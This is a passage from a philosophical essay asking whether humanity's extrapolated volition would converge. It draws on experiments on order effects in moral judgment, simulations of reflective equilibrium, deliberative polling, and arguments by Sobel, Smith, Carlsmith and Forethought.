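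In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated the act in Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. When Switch came first, 24 percent gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45 percent when it came second.

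Asking people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but did not detectably shrink the order effect. Training in philosophy, familiarity with the trolley problem, and having had a stable opinion about it beforehand did not detectably shrink it either. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the two cases alike was 26 percent in one order and 56 percent in the other. With only 99 specialists in that comparison, the apparently larger effect could be chance. Still, these results count against the "expertise defense", the reply that findings about laypeople need not apply to trained philosophers, which is discussed in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

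Because the two groups differed by 21 points, at least 21 percent of people would have changed whether they rated Push and Switch alike if they had gone through the cases in the other order. The share could be as high as 69 percent if many people would have changed in opposite directions. The experiment cannot narrow this range because each person went through only one order.

The effect on principles did not reappear in the second study, where 59 percent of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second. But instead of Push, half the participants saw a new case, Drop, in which pulling a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Only 66 philosophers took the version closest to the original study, too few to rule out an effect as large as the first one. So there is good evidence that order changes people's judgments of cases, but mixed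 evidence that it changes their principles.

The example people saw affected their answers about one principle. Among philosophers, 32 percent of those who had seen Drop said that harming one person face to face to help several was morally better than doing it impersonally, compared with 22 percent of those who had seen Push.

Wording had a larger effect than order. Participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in an emergency, such as saving 200 of 800 people for sure or taking a one in four chance of saving all of them. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the descriptions counted the people who would die, compared with 32 percent when they counted the people saved. Yudkowsky had conceded that a person's answer might depend on how somebody explains their circular preferences to them, and in this experiment changing only the wording of the options shifted the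 answers.

These experiments show that the order of cases affects people's judgments over a few minutes, but not whether the effect lasts. Participants given time to reflect typically spent about a minute and a half on the first trolley case, and nobody checked what they thought a year later. Fifty years of growing up might erase the effect of seeing Push first, or might amplify it, as Pólya's urn amplifies early draws.

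### How a computer reaches reflective equilibrium

Goodman and Rawls's reflective equilibrium is both a procedure and a goal. The procedure begins with a person's judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a first problem is deciding which judgments to include, and a permissive view allows any opinion. The person then looks for principles that account for the judgments, gives up judgments that fit badly, improves the principles, and continues until the judgments and principles agree.

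Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned this description into an algorithm. Their agent has a small pool of sentences, the negations of those sentences, and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. The sentences she accepts are her *commitments*. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. Three scores rate the combination:

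- *Account* is high when the theory implies her commitments and little else.
- *Systematicity* is high when a few principles imply a lot.
- *Faithfulness* falls when she denies or drops commitments she started with.

The overall score is

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

where the three weights α add up to 1. The agent then goes through these steps:

1. Keep the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest Z.
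2. Keep the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest Z.
3. Repeat both steps until neither changes anything.

If several options tie, the program picks one at random. Z never falls, and there are only finitely many combinations, so the process always stops. The agent reaches a *full equilibrium* if her theory implies exactly her commitments and no other combination would score higher given where she started.

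One of their examples shows how a single agent can have two such endings. The original uses only symbols, so the details here are invented. Mira starts with five judgments about punishment: (1) judges should speak kindly to offenders, (2) elderly thieves should leave prison early, (3) nobody should torture prisoners, (4) murderers should serve their full sentences, and (5) fines should match the damage. A principle of mercy implies the first three judgments and contradicts the fourth. A principle of desert implies the last three and contradicts the second.

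In the first step, two theories tie. One combines desert with speaking kindly to offenders, and the other mercy with matching fines. Suppose the program picks the first. Mira gives up early release for elderly thieves, which desert rules out. She then drops the principle about kind words, because a theory with one principle is more systematic, and finally the judgment about kind words, which her theory no longer supports. She is now in full equilibrium as a believer in desert. If the program had picked the second theory, she would have become a believer in mercy with no opinion about fines. The two end states have equally high scores, and the only one of her original judgments they share is the one about torture.

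Beisbart and colleagues also ran the procedure from 500 random starting points and found that 95 percent of the runs stopped at a state with the highest possible score. The procedure is therefore good at finding a best answer, but both of Mira's endings are best answers, so a high success rate doesn't mean that runs converge.

### How often simulated agents end alike

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the same model to count the outcomes of reflection. He generated 13,000 random networks of arguments, each with seven sentences and their negations, and gave each network two random sets of starting commitments. Of these 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and he excluded the rest.

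Of those 13,621 starting points, 10,440 (77 percent) had only one full equilibrium, however ties were broken. The other 23 percent had several, as Mira does. In 2,444 networks, both starting points had exactly one equilibrium, and Freivogel found that the two equilibria were the same in 648 of these networks (27 percent). In this model, then, a person's starting point matters much more than how ties are broken.

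The 77 percent figure probably overstates how predictable reflection is. The agent surveys every possible theory at once, then every possible set of commitments, so she never hears one argument before another. Two runs from the same start can diverge only when a tie is broken at random. Freivogel expects more ties, and therefore more endings, in realistic problems, which can easily involve a hundred sentences instead of seven.

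He also tested for compatibility, a weaker kind of agreement in which one person could hold both sets of commitments without contradiction. Reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7 percent to 31 percent. Some of that increase has little to do with two people's views moving closer. Many random starting points contradict themselves, so they cannot be compatible with anything until reflection removes the internal contradiction, which Yudkowsky would call muddle. Reflection also made 17 percent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible, because each agent had adopted a neat theory that ruled out the other's.

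The results depend on the weights, which somebody has to choose. Freivogel repeated the simulations with four other settings.

| Weight on account | Weight on systematicity | Weight on faithfulness | Starting points with only one ending | Pairs of starting points with the same ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 83 percent | 34 percent |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 78 percent | 31 percent |
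| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 77 percent | 27 percent |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 79 percent | 24 percent |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 78 percent | 15 percent |

Freivogel attributes most of the agreement to systematicity, since a preference for simple theories leaves fewer theories to choose from. The pattern for faithfulness is at least as clear, with agreement between different starting points falling from around 30 percent to 15 percent as agents care more about the views they began with. If this holds for people, a procedure can make them agree more by letting them drift further from their present views, so a machine that reports high convergence should also report how much drift it allowed. In each of these simulations both agents used the same weights, although real people might not. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the weights should depend on the method itself, the topic or the individual.

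Freivogel tested the complaint that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. In each of 30 networks, he started an agent from every one of the 2,186 possible sets of commitments. In a typical network, about 870 starting points led to full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different endpoints. He takes this as an answer to the complaint and recommends a pluralist view, on which several endpoints can be justified.

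Twenty-two endings are still a problem for a machine that has to act on one of them. In all 30 networks, every sentence appeared in some ending and its negation in another, so there was nothing on which all the endings agreed. But the starting points included every possible combination of opinions, and people start much closer together, so the result is less alarming for them.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024) give a more general reason for caution in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They tested the original model and three variants over a wide range of settings and found that the behavior depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. They concluded that they could not say anything general about how well the models perform. The figures of 77 and 27 percent therefore describe small random networks under particular settings and are not estimates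 for people.

### Agents that meet one case at a time

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built agents that classify cases one by one instead of seeing everything at once. A philosopher might do the same with stories about whether Emma knows that there is a diamond in her pocket. Each case has five yes-or-no features, such as whether a thief tried to steal the diamond. Each rule has a central case and a tolerance, which is how far another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them.

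When a rule conflicts with an agent's intuition about a case, she can move the rule's central case, change its tolerance, ignore the intuition or postpone the decision. Two agents who both move the central case can still end up with different rules. Suppose cases have four features, and an agent's rule accepts any case that differs from YYYN in at most one. She meets NYYY, which differs in two but which she feels she should accept. She can move the center to NYYN or to YYYY. Both new rules accept the old center and the new case, but they disagree about six other cases. She has no reason to prefer either, yet her choice determines which rule she applies to later cases.

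The simulations ran ten such agents without letting them communicate. Every agent always reached an equilibrium, but when the ten started from different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. They agreed more when they all started from the same rule, but still often diverged, and they diverged more when more of the cases came with intuitions. A person with many moral intuitions has more occasions to revise her rule, and she can make each revision in more than one way.

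The agents agreed most when they had the same starting rule, way of handling conflicts, ranking of features by importance, number of intuitions and order of cases, but even then they did not always reach the same result. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that people share all of this, and suggest that real communities reach agreement by talking to each other. Agents who mostly adjusted their tolerance agreed more than those who mostly moved the central case, partly because they had only four tolerance levels. Some of them lowered their tolerance until they accepted no cases, which shows that a worse method can produce more agreement.

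The model probably exaggerates the divergence by assuming that an agent never reconsiders a case she has accepted or rejected, and that later changes to her rule must respect those verdicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted this restriction to guarantee that each agent would settle, and they argue that real people would find it no easier to agree. But the restriction also makes early accidents permanent. An agent who could revise her verdicts might undo some of those accidents, so she could take longer to settle and still end up closer to the others.

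Neither model can show whether real people's conclusions ever settle. A commenter in the forum thread *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* suggested that a person's conclusions might keep moving among several stable regions as they revisit old arguments. Beisbart and colleagues' model excludes this by using a score that never falls, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter's excludes it by removing the intuition from any case that an agent puts off.

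### Groups that discuss the same question

Deliberative polls come closer to the condition in extrapolated volition that people had "grown up farther together." The organizers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, call unanimity in such discussions unrealistic and look for something weaker. Suppose three neighbors have to decide what to build on an empty plot. Cleo ranks a park first, then housing, then a school. Dev ranks housing first, then a school, then a park. Eva ranks a school first, then a park, then housing. In pairwise votes, the park beats housing, housing beats the school, and the school beats the park, each by two votes to one.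 This majority cycle leaves the group with no stable choice, even though each neighbor's preferences are consistent.

Suppose that Eva, after some discussion, puts housing ahead of the park and still likes the school best. Housing then wins a majority vote against either alternative. All three neighbors can place the options on one line, from park to housing to school, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. Preferences like this are called *single-peaked*, and when an odd number of people have them, majority votes cannot form a cycle. The neighbors now agree on how the options are arranged, but they still have three different favorites.

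List and colleagues compared preferences before and after deliberative polls and found that discussion brought them closer to being single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged on one line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. An earlier version, *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, adds that the change was not merely a side effect of people agreeing more about the issue. Some political theorists reply that people can share such a line only if they first agree on what the issue is about, which is a demanding kind of agreement for a diverse society.

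Applied to extrapolation, these findings concern coherence within one run and do not show that a second run would end the same way. The example of the three neighbors illustrates why. If Eva swaps her second and third choices, housing wins. If Cleo does so instead, the school wins, and if Dev does, the park wins. In each case the group becomes perfectly single-peaked and everyone keeps their favorite, but the winner depends only on which neighbor the discussion happened to influence.

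A better test of convergence would compare the small groups within one poll, because they start from the same population and hear the same experts. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 30, and the organizers randomly divide them into groups of 15. By chance alone, the group averages will have a standard deviation of about 8 points before anyone speaks. If that figure is smaller after the discussion, the groups are converging, but if it has grown to 15, they have diverged, even if everyone within each group now agrees.

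*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examines whether discussion in such groups moves people toward the attitudes they would have with unlimited information and reflection, which is very close to an extrapolated volition. It lists three ways discussion might fail to do this: the members of a group may become more alike, their average may move toward the nearer extreme, or part of the group may pull the others toward its own position.

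Comparing small groups would still miss the effects of decisions that apply to a whole poll. For a recent American poll on democratic reforms, Fishkin and his colleagues asked a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists to draw up the list of proposals, according to Democracy Journal. A different panel might have chosen different proposals, and every group would have discussed those instead.

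### Copies of one language model

Unlike a person, a language model can start again with no memory of its last attempt. A researcher could describe Mira to it, present the arguments about punishment in a random order, let it reflect at length, and repeat this a thousand times. This would measure how much its answers depend on the order of the arguments and on the randomness in how it generates text.

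Even if all thousand copies came to believe in mercy, we would learn little about people, because the copies share the same training and therefore the same biases. If the developers rewarded forgiving answers, the copies would agree on mercy whether or not the real Mira would. Asking the model to play a thousand different people helps only a little, because all thousand characters come from one model's idea of what people are like.

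Agreement between the copies can be weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose we think there is an even chance that people like Mira would converge. The copies agree with probability 0.95 if such people would converge, and with probability 0.90 if they wouldn't, because the copies share their training. Agreement should then raise our estimate from 50 percent to only about 51 percent, while disagreement should lower it to about 33 percent. With these numbers, disagreement is better evidence than agreement, though it might reflect only a quirk of the model.

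Using models from several companies would help somewhat, but the models probably learned from much of the same text. Comparing a model with people on a task that people have already done would be more useful. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants, for example, rated Push and Switch alike much more often in one order than in the other. If copies of a model show no such difference, the model is missing a source of spread that people have. But a model might reproduce the difference only because the study was in its training data, so the comparison should use cases that researchers have tried on people but not yet published.

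## Arguments for and against convergence under ideal conditions

Nobody has observed a person mature for fifty years with access to all the facts, so claims about where that would lead have to rely on argument.

Philosophers use the word convergence both for agreement between runs and for agreement between people. It can therefore stand for three claims of very different strength:

- *Convergence for one person*: every reasonable way of extrapolating Fred ends in the same values.
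- *Convergence for humanity*: every reasonable way of extrapolating any human being ends in the same values, so Fred and Steve end up agreeing.
- *Convergence for most possible minds*: aliens and machines that reason well would reach those values too, wherever they started.

If humanity's extrapolated volition converges, so does each person's. But two people could each be perfectly predictable and still end up as enemies, so we can infer little about humanity from one person's convergence. Most possible minds might also agree on something no human would ever accept, in which case their agreement wouldn't help us.

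CEV requires people's extrapolated wishes to agree only on some important questions, such as whether to turn the solar system into paperclips. Others have relied on much more agreement, and an argument that refutes their claim may not refute Yudkowsky's.

### One person with all the facts

The simplest argument for convergence generalizes from Fred and the boxes. What Fred wants depends on what he believes and how well he reasons. There is only one set of true facts, and a valid argument is valid for everyone. So once Fred knows everything relevant and makes no mistakes, nothing could make two runs end differently.

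But the facts settled Fred's choice only because he already wanted the diamond. The woman who became a pacifist, a soldier or a hermit in different runs may learn the same facts about war in every run and still come to care about them differently.

It is also doubtful that anyone could have all the relevant facts in mind. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), David Sobel counts himself and Connie Rosati among several philosophers who see serious conceptual problems in fully informed deliberation. They were criticizing the theory that a person's good is whatever she would want for herself with full information.

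One difficulty is that a single person may not be able to hold all the relevant experiences in view at once. Suppose the woman has to choose between her possible lives, knowing what each is like from the inside. She has to know how it feels to be a hermit who has gone thirty years without wanting company, and how it feels to be a soldier who trusts a dozen comrades without a second thought. But vivid memories of a regiment would make her a different hermit from the one she would have been. A machine could give her one life at a time and erase her memory in between, but then she could not compare them. If it restored all the memories at the end, the most recent life might bias her view of the others.

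A defender of extrapolation can reply that the idealized person doesn't need perfect acquaintance with every life. People choose careers with far less, and a good sample of experiences might be enough. This reply works if every reasonable sample would lead her to the same choice, but that is what the argument was supposed to establish.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether people's values are similar enough to converge after reflection. He has also argued that there may be no single answer even for one person. If a robot had the goal of making paperclips written into its code, engineers could make it much smarter and then check that the goal hadn't changed. People instead have a tangle of desires, habits and judgments, which the extrapolation procedure turns into a goal. Nobody can check whether the procedure preserved a person's goal, because there was no definite goal beforehand.

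Suppose you think of yourself as an altruist, but reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or bad logic, would turn you into an egoist. Should your extrapolation include reading it? The change looks like brainwashing before you read the novel, but you would call it an insight afterward. The condition that you "knew more" seems to favor reading it, but it seems strange for your values to depend on one novel.

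Carlsmith considers several ways to choose a procedure for idealizing a person's values. One is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person values. Supplying facts might qualify, but adding empathy, calm or consistency already involves a judgment about what matters. Another is to use the procedure that the person prefers now. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else, and some would choose a procedure that protects their favorite beliefs from ever being questioned. A third is to let the idealized person choose, but almost any procedure can produce someone who approves of it. For example, somebody whom a machine has brainwashed into loving paperclips will be grateful for the brainwashing. Yudkowsky's method of repeating the question until the answer stops changing has this weakness, because a bad procedure can also reach a stable answer.

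Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would devote the world's resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he does not conclude that anything goes. The idealized versions of one person are therefore more likely to converge on what to avoid than on what to aim for, but convergence on what to avoid does not imply that the person has one ideal future.

### Errors that hide disagreement, and errors that hide agreement

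Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to make people agree more, because it would remove the mistakes and unwanted impulses behind many disputes. It would also remove decisions that people would not want in their extrapolated volitions, perhaps including a vote cast out of spite.

Some disputes depend on factual mistakes. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) discusses whether people would come to agree about the best future after advanced AI arrives. It gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, so better information would settle their disagreement.

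But better information can also end an agreement. Suppose two neighbors oppose a dam, one because she thinks it will flood the village and the other because he thinks people should leave wild rivers alone. If an engineer convinces them both that the village is safe, only she will change her mind.

A simple model shows which effect is larger. Two people answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and on each question, factual mistakes flip each person's answer with probability 0.2, independently of the other's. If their values would lead to the same answer on 90 percent of the questions, they now agree on only 64 percent, and correcting their mistakes would raise agreement to 90 percent. But if their values match on only 30 percent, they now agree on 43 percent, and correcting their mistakes would lower agreement to 30 percent. At 50 percent, correcting mistakes doesn't change how often they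 agree. In this model, knowing more reveals how far people's values already agree, so the model supports Yudkowsky's conclusion only if their values match on more than half of the questions.

Weakening unwanted impulses makes people more alike if they disown the same impulses. But if one man is ashamed of his anger and another of his timidity, each would lose the trait he dislikes, and the difference between them might grow.

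### Gandhi, lasers and two altruists

Yudkowsky had another reason for optimism, which doesn't depend on correcting mistakes. He thought that hatreds cancel out, while benevolent wishes such as those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up like the photons in a laser. He wrote that love might be said to obey "Bose-Einstein statistics" and hatred "Fermi-Dirac statistics". Bose-Einstein statistics apply to particles such as photons, many of which can share the same state, while Fermi-Dirac statistics apply to particles such as electrons, which can't share a state with another of their kind.

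The argument depends on the assumption that people who wish everyone well wish for compatible things. Suppose two altruists, Nadia and Tomas, disagree about grief. Nadia wants a future in which nobody ever feels it again. Tomas thinks that people who cannot grieve cannot fully love, and he wants everyone to keep the capacity. Both would risk their lives for a stranger, and they wish each other no harm. But each would see the other's preferred future as a tragedy.

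If Nadia and Tomas each cared only about their own life, Nadia could give up grief and Tomas could keep it. But they care about everyone, so they also disagree about how billions of other people should live.

A laser illustrates the same gap. It needs light waves that are in step, not just photons that can share a state. A hundred equal waves are 10,000 times as bright as one when they are in step, but on average only 100 times as bright when their timing is random. Two equal waves that are exactly out of step cancel completely. Similarly, Gandhi and King may have been in step because they agreed about much more than loving everyone.

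A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that Nadia, if she cares about Tomas, will care about what he wants for himself and let him keep his grief. That would remove much of the conflict, but it wouldn't settle what to do about people who cannot yet choose, since every child must be born either with the capacity for grief or without it. Yudkowsky noticed a similar problem with infants. He feared that extrapolating an infant's volition too literally might keep the infant from ever becoming an ordinary adult. He expected most people to want to prevent that, but admitted that a later civilization might see nothing wrong with it.

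Hateful wishes don't always cancel out either. If nine tenths of a population hate the same tenth, their wishes reinforce each other. Selfish people can also agree at the expense of others. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20 percent of people are nice or would become so under extrapolation. The other 80 percent might then adopt a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. The majority would lose nothing under this rule, and only the nice minority would object. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

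He offered two replies. The first was that the wish to be a better person seems to exist in every culture, though he called his evidence for this worthless. In the second, he argued that critics who think most people are rotten must be comparing them with an image of something nicer, and that an extrapolation could find this image because it came from a human mind. That is a good reply to anyone who claims that humanity contains no decency at all, but it does much less to show that decency would prevail in the extrapolation, because the image might exist only in the minds of the 20 percent.

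### What present agreement and past progress can tell us

People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and over the last few centuries many societies have turned against slavery and extended rights to women. Both patterns make further convergence seem plausible, but they may not continue.

Forethought argues that much of the present agreement is about means. Good health helps with almost any goal, so people who think only pleasure matters and people who think what matters is getting what you want both value it. While technology is limited, both groups work on the same diseases. But with very advanced technology, the first group might aim for undifferentiated bliss, in which people have few wishes left to satisfy, and the second might regard that as a terrible waste.

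Social pressure also creates agreement. The Mormon Church had long endorsed polygamy, but the United States government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 the Church's president reported a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People who reflected without such pressure might agree less.

Forethought also worries that people have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 meters must still be near each other, but that is little evidence of where they will be after 100 miles. People could move much further apart if they could also redesign their own minds or rely on AI advisers with different training.

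Whether a longer walk separates people depends on whether anything draws them together. Suppose two people start side by side and take one-meter steps in random directions. After 100 steps they are typically about 14 meters apart, and after 10,000 steps about 140. Suppose instead that each step also takes them 1 percent of the way back toward a shared landmark. In the long run they will typically be about 10 meters apart, even if they started miles from each other. Friedman's urn had a pull of this kind, unlike Pólya's. Forethought's analogy is a good reason not to infer future agreement from present agreement, but it gives no independent reason to think the pull is missing.

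Believers in moral progress think they can see the pull at work. Forethought answers that modern people naturally approve of history's direction, since the same history gave them their values. It suggests several explanations for the spread of liberal values that would not guarantee any further progress:

- Liberal societies happened to win. Had Germany won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian.
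- Liberal values suit industrial economies, and could lose that advantage once human labor has no economic value.
- Countries that trade with each other have reasons to conform.

Even a real mechanism of progress may not work for every question. Oppressed groups have won rights by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens cannot do. Someday people may also design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain about it.

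We would expect roughly the same historical record whether or not people would converge under ideal conditions, so the record doesn't show that they would diverge. But anyone confident of convergence needs other grounds for it.

### Smith's claim about every rational agent

Michael Smith's argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994) requires a much stronger kind of agreement. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes the problem as how to reconcile the belief that moral statements are objective with the belief that they motivate people, if motivation comes from an agent's own subjective states. Smith's solution relies on what people would desire if they were fully rational. If they would all desire the same things, morality could be objective and still connect with desire.

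A fully rational agent, in Smith's sense, has no false beliefs, has every relevant true belief, and deliberates correctly. Someone who runs out of a building because of a false fire alarm is sensible but not fully rational, since she doesn't know the alarm is false. Deliberating correctly includes using one's imagination, being free of depression and apathy, and wanting one's desires to form a coherent and justified whole. Smith does not list the desires a rational agent must end up with, which would make convergence true by definition.

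Smith's kind of agreement also concerns what each agent wants *for herself*. If you and I each want the larger slice of cake for ourselves, our desires match in his sense, even though we want different outcomes.

An obvious objection to convergence is that rational people will always have different tastes. Smith prefers beer to wine, and many people don't. He replies that a preference can count as part of someone's circumstances. He can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a bar with good wine. Everyone could then agree on what to do in each set of circumstances, tastes included.

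Sobel thinks this is a good answer for drinks, but not for everything. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he someday wants to be. His dislike of spinach is a taste, while his opposition to cruelty is an *ideal*, which applies even to a future self who has stopped sharing it. Smith's convergence would require all rational agents to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and to share all the ideals. This requirement extends well beyond morality, since someone may want to dress fashionably even if she stops caring about fashion, without thinking that anyone else has to do the same.

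This distinction helps sort the differences between a person's extrapolated volitions. Versions of a man who prefer different pizza toppings differ in taste and can let each other eat what they like. The pacifist and the soldier may differ in their ideals, and each may want the other stopped.

Smith's evidence for convergence takes the form of an inference from history:

1. Moral argument tends to produce agreement.
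2. The best explanation is that people are discovering moral truths that reason can establish, though these truths are far from obvious.
3. Fully rational agents would therefore come to desire the same things.

He adds that people overlook how much they already agree, that argument helped to end some disputes that once looked as hopeless as today's, and that some of today's disagreement plainly comes from bad reasoning.

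Sobel replies that agreement has often had other causes. Many successful arguments contained factual or logical errors, were aimed at people in no position to object, or came from speakers who were persuasive for reasons unrelated to their case. Others persuaded people who already shared a moral vocabulary and education, and often a religion. To support his claim, Smith would need repeated historical cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. His claim also covers every possible rational agent (as Sobel remarks, we could not make ourselves right by killing the dissenters), and even these cases would involve only human beings.

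Smith also argued that without convergence there would be no reasons for action at all. If reasons differed from person to person, he thought, two people arguing about what there is reason to do would be talking about different things. Sobel answers that both can be talking about the same person's reasons, and one can be wrong, just as two people can argue about how red wine affects a particular person's body. Smith's second argument was that a desire you merely happen to have is arbitrary and cannot justify anything. Sobel replies that this assumes what Smith has to prove. On Smith's view, if rational agents turned out to disagree, you would have no reason to avoid pain, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously.

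Sobel makes a strong case against Smith's arguments for convergence, but he doesn't show that rational agents would diverge. His most important result for extrapolation is that a person's wishes can still give her reasons when nobody else's extrapolated wishes match hers.

### Convergence with and without moral truth

Someone who doubts that there are objective moral truths can still expect wide agreement. Any creatures that evolved in groups have had to deal with theft, broken promises and quarrels over food, and they may have found similar solutions, much as birds, bats and insects separately evolved wings. People also tend to move toward the views of those who know more and have thought longer, which suggests that reflection shifts views in a consistent direction. If other social species reflect in the same way, they might reach values close to ours.

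One argument against convergence is that shared rules can serve different ends. If one species loved coral reefs above everything and another loved deserts, both would probably forbid stealing, and after long reflection they might have nearly identical laws. They would still disagree about what to do with an empty planet. Our respect for people who have thought longer is also weak evidence about aliens, since those people usually come from cultures that have influenced ours.

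Yudkowsky wrote that if some moral argument were so clear that every open-minded human had to accept it, extrapolation would find it, but he didn't expect that to happen. He thought it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory was waiting to be discovered, and he thought people would have to find the answer by making the decision.

Forethought argues that widespread agreement on the right values is unlikely whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, the correct view may seem strange or even alien to most people. They might learn it and not care, just as some people accept that they ought to give more to charity but don't. If believing a moral truth automatically motivated them to act on it, they might avoid learning it. Such avoidance is less of a problem for an extrapolation than for real people, because the machine can work out what Fred would want if he knew the truth, even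 if he would rather not hear it. But if Fred also objects to the machine using those facts, the condition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" may require it to leave them out.

If there are no objective moral truths, Forethought expects disagreement over what it calls "free parameters", details that nothing forces everyone to settle the same way. Even two people who want to maximize happiness would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which sizes and types of brain produce happiness most efficiently. Each would also have to decide how much to trust intuition over simple theories, and how far reflection should be allowed to change their present views. Beisbart and colleagues simulated agents with weights for similar choices, and changing the weights changed how often the agents agreed.

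How damaging this is depends on how much agreement we need. Suppose two people have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions. On average they will agree on 18, but they have only a 12 percent chance of agreeing on all 20. Forethought wants futures that achieve most of their potential value, and it thinks that getting even a few questions wrong could lose most of that value. By that standard, agreement on 18 questions may be a failure, which is partly why Forethought puts more hope in trade between people who still disagree. A machine that only had to prevent disasters could still do a great deal with agreement on 18 questions, provided they included the ones about which outcomes count as disasters.

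## When there is no fact about what humanity wants

A machine might fail to find out what humanity wants, or there might be no fact about it to find. In the questions and answers at the end of his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky admits that enough spread could rule out CEV as a solution. In that case, he writes, "it simply would not be possible to speak of what humanity 'wanted'", even for emergency first aid.

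He gives no argument for this. It seems to need three premises:

1. Humanity wants X, in the sense that matters for CEV, only if extrapolating humanity yields X.
2. Some acceptable runs yield X, and others yield not-X.
3. Nothing singles out one of these runs as the right one.

The conclusion is that there is no fact about whether humanity wants X. Elsewhere Yudkowsky allows that humanity might want nothing because different people's volitions fail to cohere, but this argument applies even if everyone agrees within each run.

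### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is partly a definition. A hungry woman wants bread, and this is a fact about her even if different extrapolations of her volition end in ten different philosophies. Yudkowsky can accept this because his claim is about what people would want once their mistakes were corrected. So if the extrapolations spread out, there may be no fact about those corrected wants, but there can still be facts about people's ordinary wants. Ordinary wants are sometimes a bad guide, as when Fred asks for the wrong box, but the woman's wish for bread doesn't depend on a mistake.

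Runs count toward Premise 2 if they differ because of physical chance, the order of arguments or the choice of procedure. Runs that differ only because of the machine's ignorance don't count, since they are guesses about a single answer.

The amount of disagreement also depends on which runs count as acceptable. Suppose 30 percent of runs yield not-X, and in all of them a demagogue has hypnotized the population. Excluding runs with hypnosis would then remove the disagreement. This is legitimate if the rule applies equally to runs that end in X. But someone who looks for flaws only in runs whose endings she dislikes can always make the remaining ones agree.

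Premise 3 is the most interesting, because several things might single out a run. People's own wishes about how to reflect might do so, if they have clear ones. Another suggestion is to take whatever answer most runs reach, but that requires a probability for each run. Physics supplies probabilities for quantum events, but nothing similar exists for procedures. Suppose people want X in every run under one procedure and in 40 percent of runs under another. If the two procedures count equally, people want X in 70 percent of runs. If somebody divides the second procedure into nine slight variants and counts all ten procedures equally, the figure drops to 46 percent, though nobody's values have changed.

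If you predict how a coin will land tomorrow, the toss will settle whether you were right. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, discusses Alan Hájek's observation that events eventually settle claims about the future but never settle claims about what chance would have produced. Extrapolated humanity resembles a coin that nobody tosses, because the machine has to produce its answer before people have spent fifty years growing up, and whatever it does with the answer will change those fifty years.

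Some philosophers think there is a fact even about how the untossed coin would have landed. On their view, if you had tossed it 1,000 times, it would have landed heads some particular number of times, although no physical law determines the number. Hájek's *Contra counterfactism* (2020) argues against this view, and notes that some of its supporters have to believe that some facts about what would have happened have no further explanation. If the supporters are right, there is a fact about which course humanity's reflection would have taken, and premise 3 is false. But no brain scan or calculation could reveal this fact, so a machine couldn't use it.

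Premise 3 is therefore plausible wherever the runs differ because of chance or a choice that people's own wishes leave open. But the conclusion doesn't follow yet, because "Extrapolating humanity yields X" sounds as if there were only one result. When there are several, we still need to know what would make it true that humanity would want X.

### Five readings of "humanity would want X"

In the earlier example of private property, everyone ends up wanting to keep it in 70 percent of acceptable runs and to abolish it in the other 30 percent. If nobody disputes these probabilities, would humanity want to keep private property?

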